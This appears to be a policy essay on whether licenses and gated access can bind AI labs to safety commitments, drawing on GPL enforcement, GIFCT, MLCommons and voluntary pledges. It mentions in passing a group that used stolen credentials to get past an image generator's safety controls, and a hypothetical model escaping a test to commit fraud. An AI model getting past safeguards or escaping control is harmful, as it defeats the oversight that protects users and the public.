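The findings are therefore weak evidence of how often people break use restrictions, but fairly strong evidence that the restrictions don't reach the next user. In one example from Jewitt and colleagues, the license for a language model called SOLAR forbids commercial use, but a GitHub application that uses the model declares no license, so a company that builds on the application gets no warning. Restrictions could be lost more or less often than the study found, because the researchers could trace only the 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face that declare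 their training data.

An audit program is less exposed to laundering than a model, because a lab runs it in-house and rarely passes it on. A content classifier is more exposed, since developers build classifiers into products and adapt them. A collection of test prompts could lose its terms as soon as someone merged it into a larger data set. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or gated access, because labels alone won't ensure it.

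### What AI developers have done about breaches

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. Some had suspended accounts, which works only for models that the developer hosts. No later suit by a developer over a behavioral-use clause has become widely known, though a private settlement or a small case could easily go unnoticed.

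Licenses for Stable Diffusion forbid uses that harass or exploit people, and many people have used open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that did this. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, and none of the companies that made the models was a plaintiff. The case shows that it was possible to identify at least some of the violators and take them to court.

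In December 2024, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get past the safety controls on its image generator. Its case relied mainly on laws against hacking and similar abuses, which apply whether or not anyone accepted a license.

Henderson and Lemley think the lack of suits is due to the developers' uncertain legal position rather than cost, since the companies involved are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley's tests also suggest that some clauses matter little to the companies that wrote them. Several developers forbid people to use their models for professional advice, yet the models answered medical, financial and legal questions without objection. A clause that a developer doesn't enforce in its own product may exist mainly to shift blame to the user.

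Disputes about money have gone further. When DeepSeek's R1 model gave answers much like those of OpenAI's o1, some accused DeepSeek of "IP theft", because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competitors. OpenAI had not sued when Henderson and Lemley wrote. Fastcase, which owns a database of legal materials, did sue a customer, the AI company Alexi. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase accused Alexi of using its data outside the license, then terminated the license and sued for breach of contract and other wrongs. Alexi denied any breach and in December 2025 asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement while the case went on. The license covered data rather than a model, and the dispute was not about safety. But Fastcase had a business to protect, and Alexi's request suggests that losing the license hurt Alexi.

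#### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-documented breach of a safety term involves Meta's Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about military operations. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

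Meta's terms forbid military use. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. But it could not withdraw a model already on someone else's computers, and it has not publicly announced any legal action. The following July, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge.

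The harm may have been slight. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data that goes into most such models. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. In a second paper, researchers at a state aircraft maker with military ties described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in electronic warfare.

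Both uses became known because the researchers published papers about them. A military laboratory that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defense agencies and their contractors. The ban therefore depended partly on who the user was, and Meta could waive it for users it approved of.

#### Cursor and Kimi

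A dispute over attribution began in March 2026 when Cursor, an AI coding company then valued at $29.3 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it, and seeing a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

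Cursor quickly confirmed the connection. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to name the base model from the start. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports the company's defense that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company built the model by further training Kimi K2.5.

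It is less clear whether Cursor broke the license. Moonshot's license for K2 required products with over $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, and K2.5 also came under a modified MIT license. Cursor had announced annual revenue of more than $1 billion by late 2025, so it would have easily passed that threshold. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The terms of that partnership are not public, but if they waived the duty to display the name, Cursor did not breach the license.

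Publicity settled the matter in a few days without a lawsuit, probably because naming the model did Cursor little harm and Moonshot gained from the attention. A lab that had broken a promise that was burdensome to keep would have had more reason to resist.

| Dispute | Term at issue | Main concern | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT (2024) | Llama's ban on military use | Safety | Meta called the use unauthorized |
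| Sexual images made with open models | Bans on harassment and exploitation | Safety | A city attorney sued website operators, and the model makers did not |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | OpenAI's ban on building competing models | Money | Public accusations |
| Fastcase and Alexi (2025) | Limits on the use of a legal database | Money | Fastcase ended the license and sued |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Duty to display Kimi's name | Attribution | Cursor named the model, and Moonshot said the use was authorized |

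### Who enforced the GPL

The GPL had a similar problem at first. Companies built GPL software into their products and ignored the license terms, and the programmers who owned the copyright seldom had the money to enforce them. Enforcement became regular only when a few people made it their job.

Harald Welte, a German programmer who had written part of the firewall code in Linux, was one of the first developers to enforce Linux's license, the GPL, in court. In April 2004 a Munich court granted him an injunction against Sitecom, which sold network equipment containing the code without following the GPL. Welte then pursued other electronics makers through a project called gpl-violations.org and settled most of the cases privately.

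The first American suits concerned BusyBox, a set of small programs found in many routers and televisions. In 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center, a nonprofit legal organization, sued Monsoon Multimedia on behalf of two BusyBox developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. In 2009 Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit behind the Vizio suit, sued 14 companies at once, including the retailer Best Buy. Jewitt and colleagues note that enforcers have pursued sellers as well as manufacturers. Another defendant, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a judge ordered it to pay $90,000 in damages plus legal fees.

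The Free Software Foundation sued Cisco in 2008 over its Linksys routers. Under their settlement the next year, Cisco paid the foundation and appointed a director to oversee its compliance with free software licenses.

The Monsoon and Cisco settlements are encouraging for a safety tool maker because a source code license led both companies to promise changes in how they ran part of their business, which is something like a conduct commitment. But a court order could have stopped these companies from selling their products, which contained the licensed code, whereas an order to stop using an audit program would not stop a lab from selling its model.

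Other cases failed or took many years. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Germany in 2015 with the Conservancy's support. The courts dismissed his case because he hadn't sufficiently proved which of the disputed code was his, and he gave up in 2019 after losing an appeal. Entr'Ouvert, a French software cooperative, litigated against the telecom company Orange for over a decade before an appeals court awarded it substantial damages in 2024. Entr'Ouvert also sold commercial licenses to the same software, so it could claim lost income. Most free software projects couldn't, and neither could a nonprofit that gives away an audit program.

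These histories explain why enforcement fell to dedicated organizations. Somebody had to buy the products, extract the software and prove that it matched the free version. Hundreds of people might own parts of the copyright. The enforcers mainly wanted source code rather than money, so lawyers couldn't make a living by taking a share of what was recovered. Nonprofits could keep specialists on staff and use what they learned in one case in others. They also tried persuasion first, and in 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published principles that made lawsuits a last resort.

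Enforcement also had a downside. Landley, one of the original BusyBox plaintiffs, later complained that a dozen lawsuits had not added a single line of code to the project. He then wrote Toybox, a replacement under a permissive license, which Google now includes in Android. A safety tool maker that sued a lab could likewise encourage the whole industry to pay for a substitute.

The makers of AI models have no equivalent of these nonprofits. The 2020 proposal for behavioral-use licenses suggested that developers pool information and legal help, but no group has become known for suing to enforce such licenses. Copyright owners in other industries have organized well. Jewitt and colleagues describe how a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that had circulated under an MIT label. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a suit over its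 use of pirated books. The writers who sued could claim damages large enough to pay for lawyers, which someone suing over a missing safety report could not.

### Holding a government to use limits

Stallman's argument that a state will exempt itself from a license was tested in 2026, though with a negotiated contract rather than a license. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Anthropic had already loosened its other terms for national security work.

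In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

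Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against it two to one on September 25. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

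Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The September ruling still stood when he wrote on November 20.

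The Pentagon wanted the limits removed before it went any further, so the dispute was not about a broken promise. The Pentagon didn't need to violate the terms in secret because it could demand new ones and drop a supplier that refused. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the customer, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from companies with fewer conditions.

The ruling could also affect tool makers who attach conditions. The majority accepted that there was a risk in contractors' use of Claude as well as the department's own. A lab that sells to the military might therefore hesitate to build an audit tool into its systems if the maker could restrict how the tool is used. The ruling applies one procurement law to one department, so other customers need not follow it, but their lawyers may well take it into account.

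### What outsiders can see

Most behavioral-use clauses are harder to check than the GPL, whose enforcers could buy a router and look at the software inside. McDuff and colleagues, who support behavioral-use licenses, describe tools for tracking whether people follow them as "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a licensed program in a company's files but can't show how the company uses it. McDuff and colleagues suggest adding hidden marks to models and their output, so that developers could recognize their own work, and creating a public place to report violations. A hidden mark might show that a hospital was using a particular model, but not whether a doctor had checked the model's answers.

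A promise to publish audit results is far easier to check, since anyone can look at the lab's website to see whether the results were posted when a model was released. A journalist or a competitor might notice a missing report before the tool maker did.

| Term | What an outsider can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is on the website | Whether staff follow it |
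| Publish audit results after each release | Whether a report appeared on time | Tests that the lab left out |
| Display the base model's name | The product's screens | A private agreement that waives the duty |
| Sign a separate agreement above a revenue limit | Published revenue | Whether the agreement exists |
| No medical advice without human review | The answers a public chatbot gives | Whether anyone reviewed them |
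| No military use | Published papers and contracts | Secret or internal projects |

Some commercial terms are nearly as hard to check as use restrictions. For example, Kimi K3's license requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. When Moonshot released K3, Willison noted that seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A customer had no obvious way to tell which of them needed an agreement or had signed one, though Moonshot could tell because it would be a party to the agreement.

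A lab's expected penalty for breaking the terms is the chance that someone detects the breach, times the chance that the tool maker then wins a penalty, times the size of that penalty. In the US, the maximum for willful infringement of one copyrighted work is $150,000. If the tool maker would win that amount in one detected case out of ten, and outsiders detect only 2 percent of hidden misuse, the expected penalty for hidden misuse is 0.02 × 0.1 × $150,000, or $300. If outsiders detect every missing report, the expected penalty for failing to report is $15,000. The more visible breach carries an expected penalty 50 times larger, but that is still trivial to a large lab. These percentages are invented, though higher ones would not change the conclusion much.

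A visible breach therefore matters mainly because it lets people act without going to court. Customers can ask about the missing report. The tool maker can refuse to supply the next version, and it could also name the lab publicly, as AI2's ImpACT licenses allowed for forbidden uses. Cursor's quick admission suggests that such pressure can work when the facts are clear and the breach is easy to fix.

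The advantage is limited to what the lab has promised to show. Outsiders can't distinguish a lab that ran twelve tests and published ten scores from one that ran only ten tests. And a deadline counted from a model's release never arrives if the lab keeps the model for its own use.

Careful drafting can make some of this visible. The license could list the default tests by name, so that a gap in the report is obvious. It could start the deadline when the lab first uses a model internally, although outsiders would then have to trust the lab about the date. It could also require the lab to keep every old version of its framework online. Readers could then see when the lab had weakened a promise, without relying on an insider to report it.

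## Trading continuing access for commitments

A nonprofit that gives a lab a copy of its audit program has little power over the lab afterward. The program keeps working even if the lab takes down its safety framework, and the nonprofit would have to go to court to stop the lab from using it. Gated access means supplying the program through an account, membership or hosted service that the provider can withdraw. If the lab takes down its framework, the provider can cut off access without going to court, and the lab has to argue to get it back.

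Suppose the nonprofit runs the audit program on its own servers. A lab connects its model, the program tests it, and the lab gets a report. If the lab takes down its framework, the nonprofit can close the account the same day, if its contract allows it. The nonprofit doesn't have to prove that it owns a copyright or that the broken promise has anything to do with copying. The lab keeps its old reports, so losing the account matters only if it wants to test another model.

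A provider can also withdraw a lab's access to a growing database, its right to use a certification mark, or its membership in a group. The lab can't keep the value of these by copying them once, because that value comes from new entries, a protected name, or the cooperation of other members.

Hosting requires the nonprofit to pay for servers and the lab to let an outsider query a model it hasn't released, which some labs would refuse to do. Gating access also doesn't remove the free rival tools that limit what a lab will promise.

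### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) already trades access to safety tools for public commitments. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter founded it in 2017 to keep terrorists from exploiting their platforms, and it later became an independent nonprofit. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), a member company must have:

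- a public policy that explicitly prohibits terrorism or violent extremism;
- a way for users to report content and appeal decisions, with a public explanation of how it works;
- a desire to explore new technical tools against terrorist activity;
- a regular transparency report that includes the number of items it takes down;
- a public commitment to human rights that cites the United Nations' principles for business and explains how they apply to content moderation;
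- support for civil society groups that challenge extremism.

Most of these are conduct commitments. A company has to report takedowns across its platform even if it barely uses GIFCT's tools, much as a lab would have to publish a framework covering models it never ran through the audit program. The criterion on technical tools is much weaker, since a company can meet it by expressing interest.

An applicant that doesn't meet the requirements gets free advice from GIFCT's staff on what to write or change. It then goes through a human rights review, after which GIFCT, its members and its Operating Board confirm the membership.

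The main technical benefit is a shared database of hashes, numbers that work like fingerprints for images, videos and documents. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash. Other members compute hashes of what their users upload and look for matches. GIFCT supports cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which also find versions that look similar. Members don't exchange the videos or any user data. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so a match doesn't automatically lead to removal.

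At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing roughly 408,000 distinct items. Only members that have signed a separate information-sharing agreement can use it.

Members added about 123,500 hashes during 2025, or 5 percent of the total. If a company could save a copy of the database before GIFCT cut it off, it would still recognize most of the older material a year later. It would miss the newest content, which is usually what platforms most urgently need to find. For example, on December 16, 2025, an attacker live-streamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. By the end of the year, the database held 6,652 hashes labeled with that attack.

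#### Who joined and what they changed

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. In 2025, Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and a small platform called 4D Hype joined, and X (formerly Twitter) left, which brought the total to 39.

GIFCT (2025) counted four first transparency reports and four new public commitments to human rights in 2024 from companies it was working with. The figures for 2025 were three and six. This is better evidence for the proposed exchange than anything in the history of restrictive licenses, because the companies published these documents while seeking or keeping a membership.

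The evidence is modest. The European Union's Digital Services Act has required many platforms to publish transparency reports since 2024, so some of these companies might have published them anyway. GIFCT also counted only documents and didn't measure whether the companies changed how they moderated content.

The newcomers may not have joined for the database, either. GIFCT's list of companies that use it or are connecting to it doesn't name any of the seven that joined in 2025. They may connect later, but membership has other benefits, including alerts during attacks, research, and what GIFCT describes as greater credibility with policymakers, users and civil society. A safety tool maker might likewise find that labs value the credibility of membership more than the tool.

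#### What GIFCT can do about a breach

GIFCT (2022) publishes a code of conduct for its technology, with five levels of response:

| Response | When GIFCT uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Private written correction | Accidental or unexpected use | The Operating Board |
| Warning from the executive director | A violation | The board, and the public without the company's name |
| Temporary ban from specific tools | A serious or sustained violation | The board, its advisory committee, and the public without the company's name |
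| Permanent ban or loss of membership | An extreme violation or a pattern of them | The public, with a detailed explanation |
| Legal action | A breach of a legal agreement that harms GIFCT or its members | The public, with a detailed explanation |

A company has 10 business days to appeal. The Operating Board then has 30 business days to decide, and its decision is final.

A small nonprofit could afford nearly all of this, since the first four responses need no lawsuit. But the code covers misuse of GIFCT's technology and sets no penalty for a member that stops publishing transparency reports or withdraws its human rights commitment. For those promises, GIFCT describes an advice program to help members keep meeting the criteria. GIFCT also removed the detailed standards of use from the public copy for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell exactly what would lead to a warning.

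GIFCT's membership updates for 2024 and 2025 don't report any expulsions, but GIFCT has refused at least one applicant. In CTC's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, the interviewer mentioned that GIFCT had once declined to approve TikTok "for controversial reasons". Fink didn't explain the decision, but said TikTok had since worked with her staff until it met all the criteria.

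Fink said X chose to leave to strengthen its internal safety work. Whatever the reason, X could give up the database and continue to operate, and threatening to withdraw access does not work on a company that is willing to leave.

The threat is also weak against a company that the others need. Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, warns that the database could become less useful if large platforms contribute fewer hashes, and notes that only YouTube reports how many it contributes. Cutting off a small platform that mostly receives hashes would barely affect GIFCT, but expelling a large contributor would leave every other member with a worse database. An audit service that writes its own tests would avoid this problem, because it wouldn't depend on the labs it might have to punish.

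### Secrecy and control by the founders

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, the three remaining founders, have permanent seats on GIFCT's Operating Board. The members elect up to two more companies each year, and chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. The board provides the operating budget, although GIFCT also introduced compulsory membership dues in 2025. The board also takes part in admissions and decides appeals. If GIFCT accused Microsoft of misusing the database, Microsoft's fellow board members would hear the appeal, and the code doesn't require Microsoft to step aside.

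The legal scholar Evelyn Douek named the best-known criticism in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), which called for transparency and accountability when platforms decide together what to remove. Slides from a later talk by Douek list more specific worries: outsiders don't know what is in the database, the definition of "glorification" is unclear, and people have no remedy for mistakes. The definition matters because, at the end of 2025, about 76 percent of the hashes with a behavior label were labeled as glorifying terrorist acts.

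In a letter to the founding companies, published by APC, human rights groups raised related concerns about GIFCT's advisory committee and its growing role in regulating speech. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among companies and experts, adds that small platforms have less capacity to review flagged material, so they may repeat a larger company's mistake. The participants wanted independent oversight and a way for users to challenge wrongful removals. One participant thought that not using such databases probably carried the larger human rights risk.

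GIFCT has responded to some of this criticism. It commissioned a human rights assessment and, according to its *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), refined its criteria for new and existing members as a result. The elected board seats also follow one of the assessment's recommendations. Fink points to the annual transparency report and argues that some tension is healthy.

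According to the report, members had left feedback on only about 2 percent of the hashes, so the companies rarely check each other's work in a way that GIFCT can see. Even with the report, an outsider can't find out whether a particular hash belongs in the database. A secret set of safety tests would raise the same problem. Labs would need a way to contest a bad result, and someone other than the tests' owner would need access to the questions.

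### PhotoDNA, MLCommons and the Open Invention Network

Three other schemes also make something valuable depend on a promise, but they ask for very different promises.

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009. It computes hashes that can identify a known image of child sexual abuse even after someone has resized or slightly altered it. Microsoft offers a free hosted version to approved organizations, which may use it only to find such images. Microsoft can enforce this behavioral-use clause by closing the account of an organization that misuses the service, but it doesn't ask for a company-wide safety policy. In the United States, the most important duty of a platform that finds such an image is to report it to a national clearinghouse, as a federal statute requires.

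MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and controls the use of the MLPerf name. Anyone can download the tests, but a company that wants to publish an official MLPerf result must submit it for review, in which other submitters can examine the work. A company that publishes an unreviewed result must state that MLCommons has not verified it. MLCommons enforces these rules through its trademark, which has an advantage over a software license because trademark law can stop a company from misusing the name even if that company never agreed to any terms.

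MLCommons also makes a safety test, AILuminate. The first full version, launched in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts, half of which MLCommons kept secret. Developers could practice on the other half, but they needed MLCommons to run the official test. A nonprofit could divide its audit program the same way, publishing practice scenarios for everyone and reserving the hidden test, and the right to advertise the score, for labs with a published framework.

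IBM, Red Hat and other technology companies started the Open Invention Network in 2005 to protect Linux from patent suits. The network gives members free licenses to its patents if they promise not to assert their own patents against a defined list of Linux-related software. The promise covers all of a member's patents, even if the member never uses any of the network's. Thousands of companies have joined, including Microsoft, which brought in more than 60,000 patents in 2018 after years of hostility toward Linux.

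Much of the network's appeal comes from its members' promises. When Microsoft joined, every other member gained protection from Microsoft's patents, so joining became more attractive to the next company. A promise by AI labs to share newly discovered attacks on AI models might have a similar effect, because each lab that joined would make membership more useful to the others. A lab's safety framework doesn't benefit its rivals in this way.

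| Scheme | What a participant gets | What it promises | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Hashes, alerts and advice | Public policies and reports about the whole platform | Tools and membership |
| PhotoDNA | A hosted image-matching service | To use it only against child abuse images | The account |
| MLCommons | The right to advertise an official score | To follow the testing and publication rules | Use of the name |
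| Open Invention Network | Patent licenses and other members' promises | Not to assert its patents against Linux | The patent licenses |

### Frontier AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to GIFCT among AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its founding announcement limited membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and are willing to contribute to the forum's joint work. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

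This is a loose trade of safety help for a conduct commitment. A company must show a commitment to safety to join, and members then receive warnings that outsiders might not. But a "strong commitment" is much harder to check than GIFCT's requirement of a report with takedown numbers. The founders also wrote criteria that they already met. The forum would change a lab's conduct only if the lab had to do something new to join, and there is no public count of such changes like the one GIFCT keeps.

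In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and through Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. The access helped the organizations with safety, and Anthropic could withdraw it because the model ran as a hosted service. But the central condition was about how they used the model. Anthropic did not present the program as a way to get other AI developers to adopt safety frameworks, which would make little sense for participants that don't develop frontier models.

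#### The Glasswing Standard

A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, proposes turning this program into a regular release process. In the first phase, the major labs and the government would agree on a standard group of organizations that get new models two or three months before the public. Each organization would regularly report whether it thought the model was safe yet. The reports would be advisory, but over time they would show which organizations judged models well.

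In the second phase, governments would build formal approval processes. One option is to require a supermajority of the early users to approve a release. Another is to delay the release until testers using the new model to attack systems stop finding many new flaws.

Under the plan, the testers, not the labs, would publicly commit to report in exchange for access. The labs would agree to a short delay and outside scrutiny, and in the first phase they would get little in return that anyone could withdraw. The post predicts that they will accept because the delay is small and opposing it would look bad. That may be true of a lab like Anthropic, which was already doing most of this voluntarily. A lab behind its competitors might consider three months a long delay.

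One commenter argued that the plan would concentrate power, because the "trustworthy" organizations would be those that were already powerful or that powerful institutions vouched for. The commenter added that attackers would have a strong motive to get through the vetting, while ordinary defenders would often not bother. The author replied that labs could watch a few dozen organizations more easily than the entire public, and could rotate the membership. The commenter answered that rotating among similar organizations wouldn't help much.

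A small group is easier to monitor, as the author says, but the commenter's point about defenders applies to any gated safety tool, because every form and review discourages some of the people the tool is meant to help. Giving some users a temporary head start does less harm than permanently excluding everyone else, so it matters a good deal whether the public eventually gets the same model. The commenter noted that Claude Fable, the later public model, restricted some of Mythos's abilities.

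#### Liability protection for certified labs

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes offering labs protection from some lawsuits, which is much more valuable than a tool. A government agency would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and a lab could choose to have one of them certify it. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified lab's models could not sue the lab under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries and other wrongs.

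Suppose a criminal uses a certified lab's model to plan a fraud. The victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the lab only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The lab's protection from lawsuits also wouldn't apply if its model escaped from a test and committed the fraud itself. The private body would audit the lab every year and could end its protection if the lab broke the standards. The government could also revoke the private body's license, which would end the protection of every lab the body had certified.

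Ball wants the oversight to cover companies rather than individual models, which change too quickly. It could include a lab's internal use of its models, its research practices and its general approach to security. These are commitments about conduct, and the possible safeguards include publishing information about evaluations and risk management.

Liability protection solves the main economic problem with offering an audit program, which is that a lab's engineers can rebuild the program themselves. Only the law can protect the lab from suits. If a lab sees a 5 percent chance of a $2 billion judgment over customer misuse, for example, protection is worth $100 million to it. The lab might accept a commitment that could delay a product in exchange for that protection, but it probably wouldn't for a better test script.

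Under this exchange, someone harmed by misuse would lose a claim against the company most able to compensate them, and the lab would lose one of its reasons to prevent the harm. The exchange improves safety only if the standards achieve more than the threat of lawsuits would have. Private bodies might compete for labs' business by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes government oversight to prevent this, but the agency might hesitate to revoke a body's license because doing so would punish careful labs along with careless ones. A nonprofit can't make this offer on its own, because limiting liability requires legislation.

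### Keeping out the labs that need help

Any condition on access keeps some companies out, and they may be the ones with the worst problems. Stabile summarizes research by the political scientist Tamar Mitts, who followed more than 100 hate groups and militant organizations across platforms. When one platform banned them, they often moved to others with weaker rules. Users suspended from Twitter who went to Gab became more likely to post hateful content. People who want to misuse AI could similarly move to a lab that had refused the condition and so lacked the safety tools.

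A company excluded from shared tools can still act against extremist content. Stabile also describes TamTam, a messaging service outside GIFCT that removed more than a dozen channels of a white supremacist network in late 2022. He suggests studying such cases to learn what monitoring and public pressure can achieve. One example is not enough to show that pressure can replace shared tools.

GIFCT reduces the problem by helping companies before they qualify. Its staff help applicants write policies, and they also search applicants' platforms for terrorist material and report what they find. Applicants get the database and other member benefits only after they qualify. Similarly, a safety tool maker could give every lab a basic audit and help with writing a framework, but reserve its newest tests for labs that publish their frameworks. The basic audit would have to be good enough to catch serious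 dangers, so the maker would have less to bargain with.

### When competitors write the conditions

US antitrust law usually allows a single independent nonprofit to decide which labs may use its tool. The law is much stricter about agreements between competitors. If the largest labs jointly owned the tool and set the terms for everyone else, a smaller lab could argue that they were using safety to keep it out of the market.

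The Supreme Court has ruled on comparable arrangements several times. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), it held that newspapers sharing a news service had violated antitrust law by letting members obstruct applications from their own competitors. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. The Court said that judges should first ask whether the group has market power or controls something companies need to compete.

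An audit tool with several free rivals would probably pass that test, but a database of attacks that every major lab relied on might not, especially if members could reject a competitor without giving reasons. GIFCT's admission process therefore looks like a risky model, since existing members help to confirm new ones. GIFCT refused TikTok, a direct rival of YouTube and Meta's Instagram, while TikTok's competitors sat on its board. There is no public evidence that competition was the reason, but published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal would make the suspicion easier to answer.

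Other groups have a similar feature. BSR describes Lantern, a program through which technology companies share signals about child abuse. Existing participants review each application before a company can join.

Good intentions would not necessarily protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement among labs to publish their test results would restrict competition very little, but the legal risk would be far greater if they agreed that nobody may release a model until all the members approve it, because that limits what the companies can sell and when.

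Ball recognizes that labs risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and argues that they need a government or private intermediary. An intermediary can help by keeping prices, release dates and product plans out of the exchange. It helps less if the labs control it, since the newspapers in the 1945 case had also acted through a separate organization. A tool maker that wants the labs' money and technical advice would therefore be safer keeping the labs out of decisions about who gets access.

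## Whether public commitments change what labs do

A lab that signs the nonprofit's license and posts a safety framework on its website may still test and release its models exactly as before. AI developers have been making promises to governments since 2023. They have mostly kept the easy ones, such as publishing documents, and have weakened several that could have stopped a release.

### The White House commitments of 2023

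Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence of compliance in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three criteria: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights.

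| Company | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Wang and colleagues list Adobe at 37 percent in one place, but their averages work only if it scored 50.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Far fewer could show that they had taken harder steps. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

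A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scoring was generous in places. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

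### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a promise very close to the one the audit tool's license would require. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

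Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had still not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Of the 12 that had, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened. The other nine published theirs afterward, most in the days before the Paris deadline.

This timing is probably the best evidence that a public promise has changed what AI companies do. Some of the nine might have written a framework eventually, but so many would probably not have finished in the same fortnight without the deadline. A license condition with a fixed date might have a similar effect.

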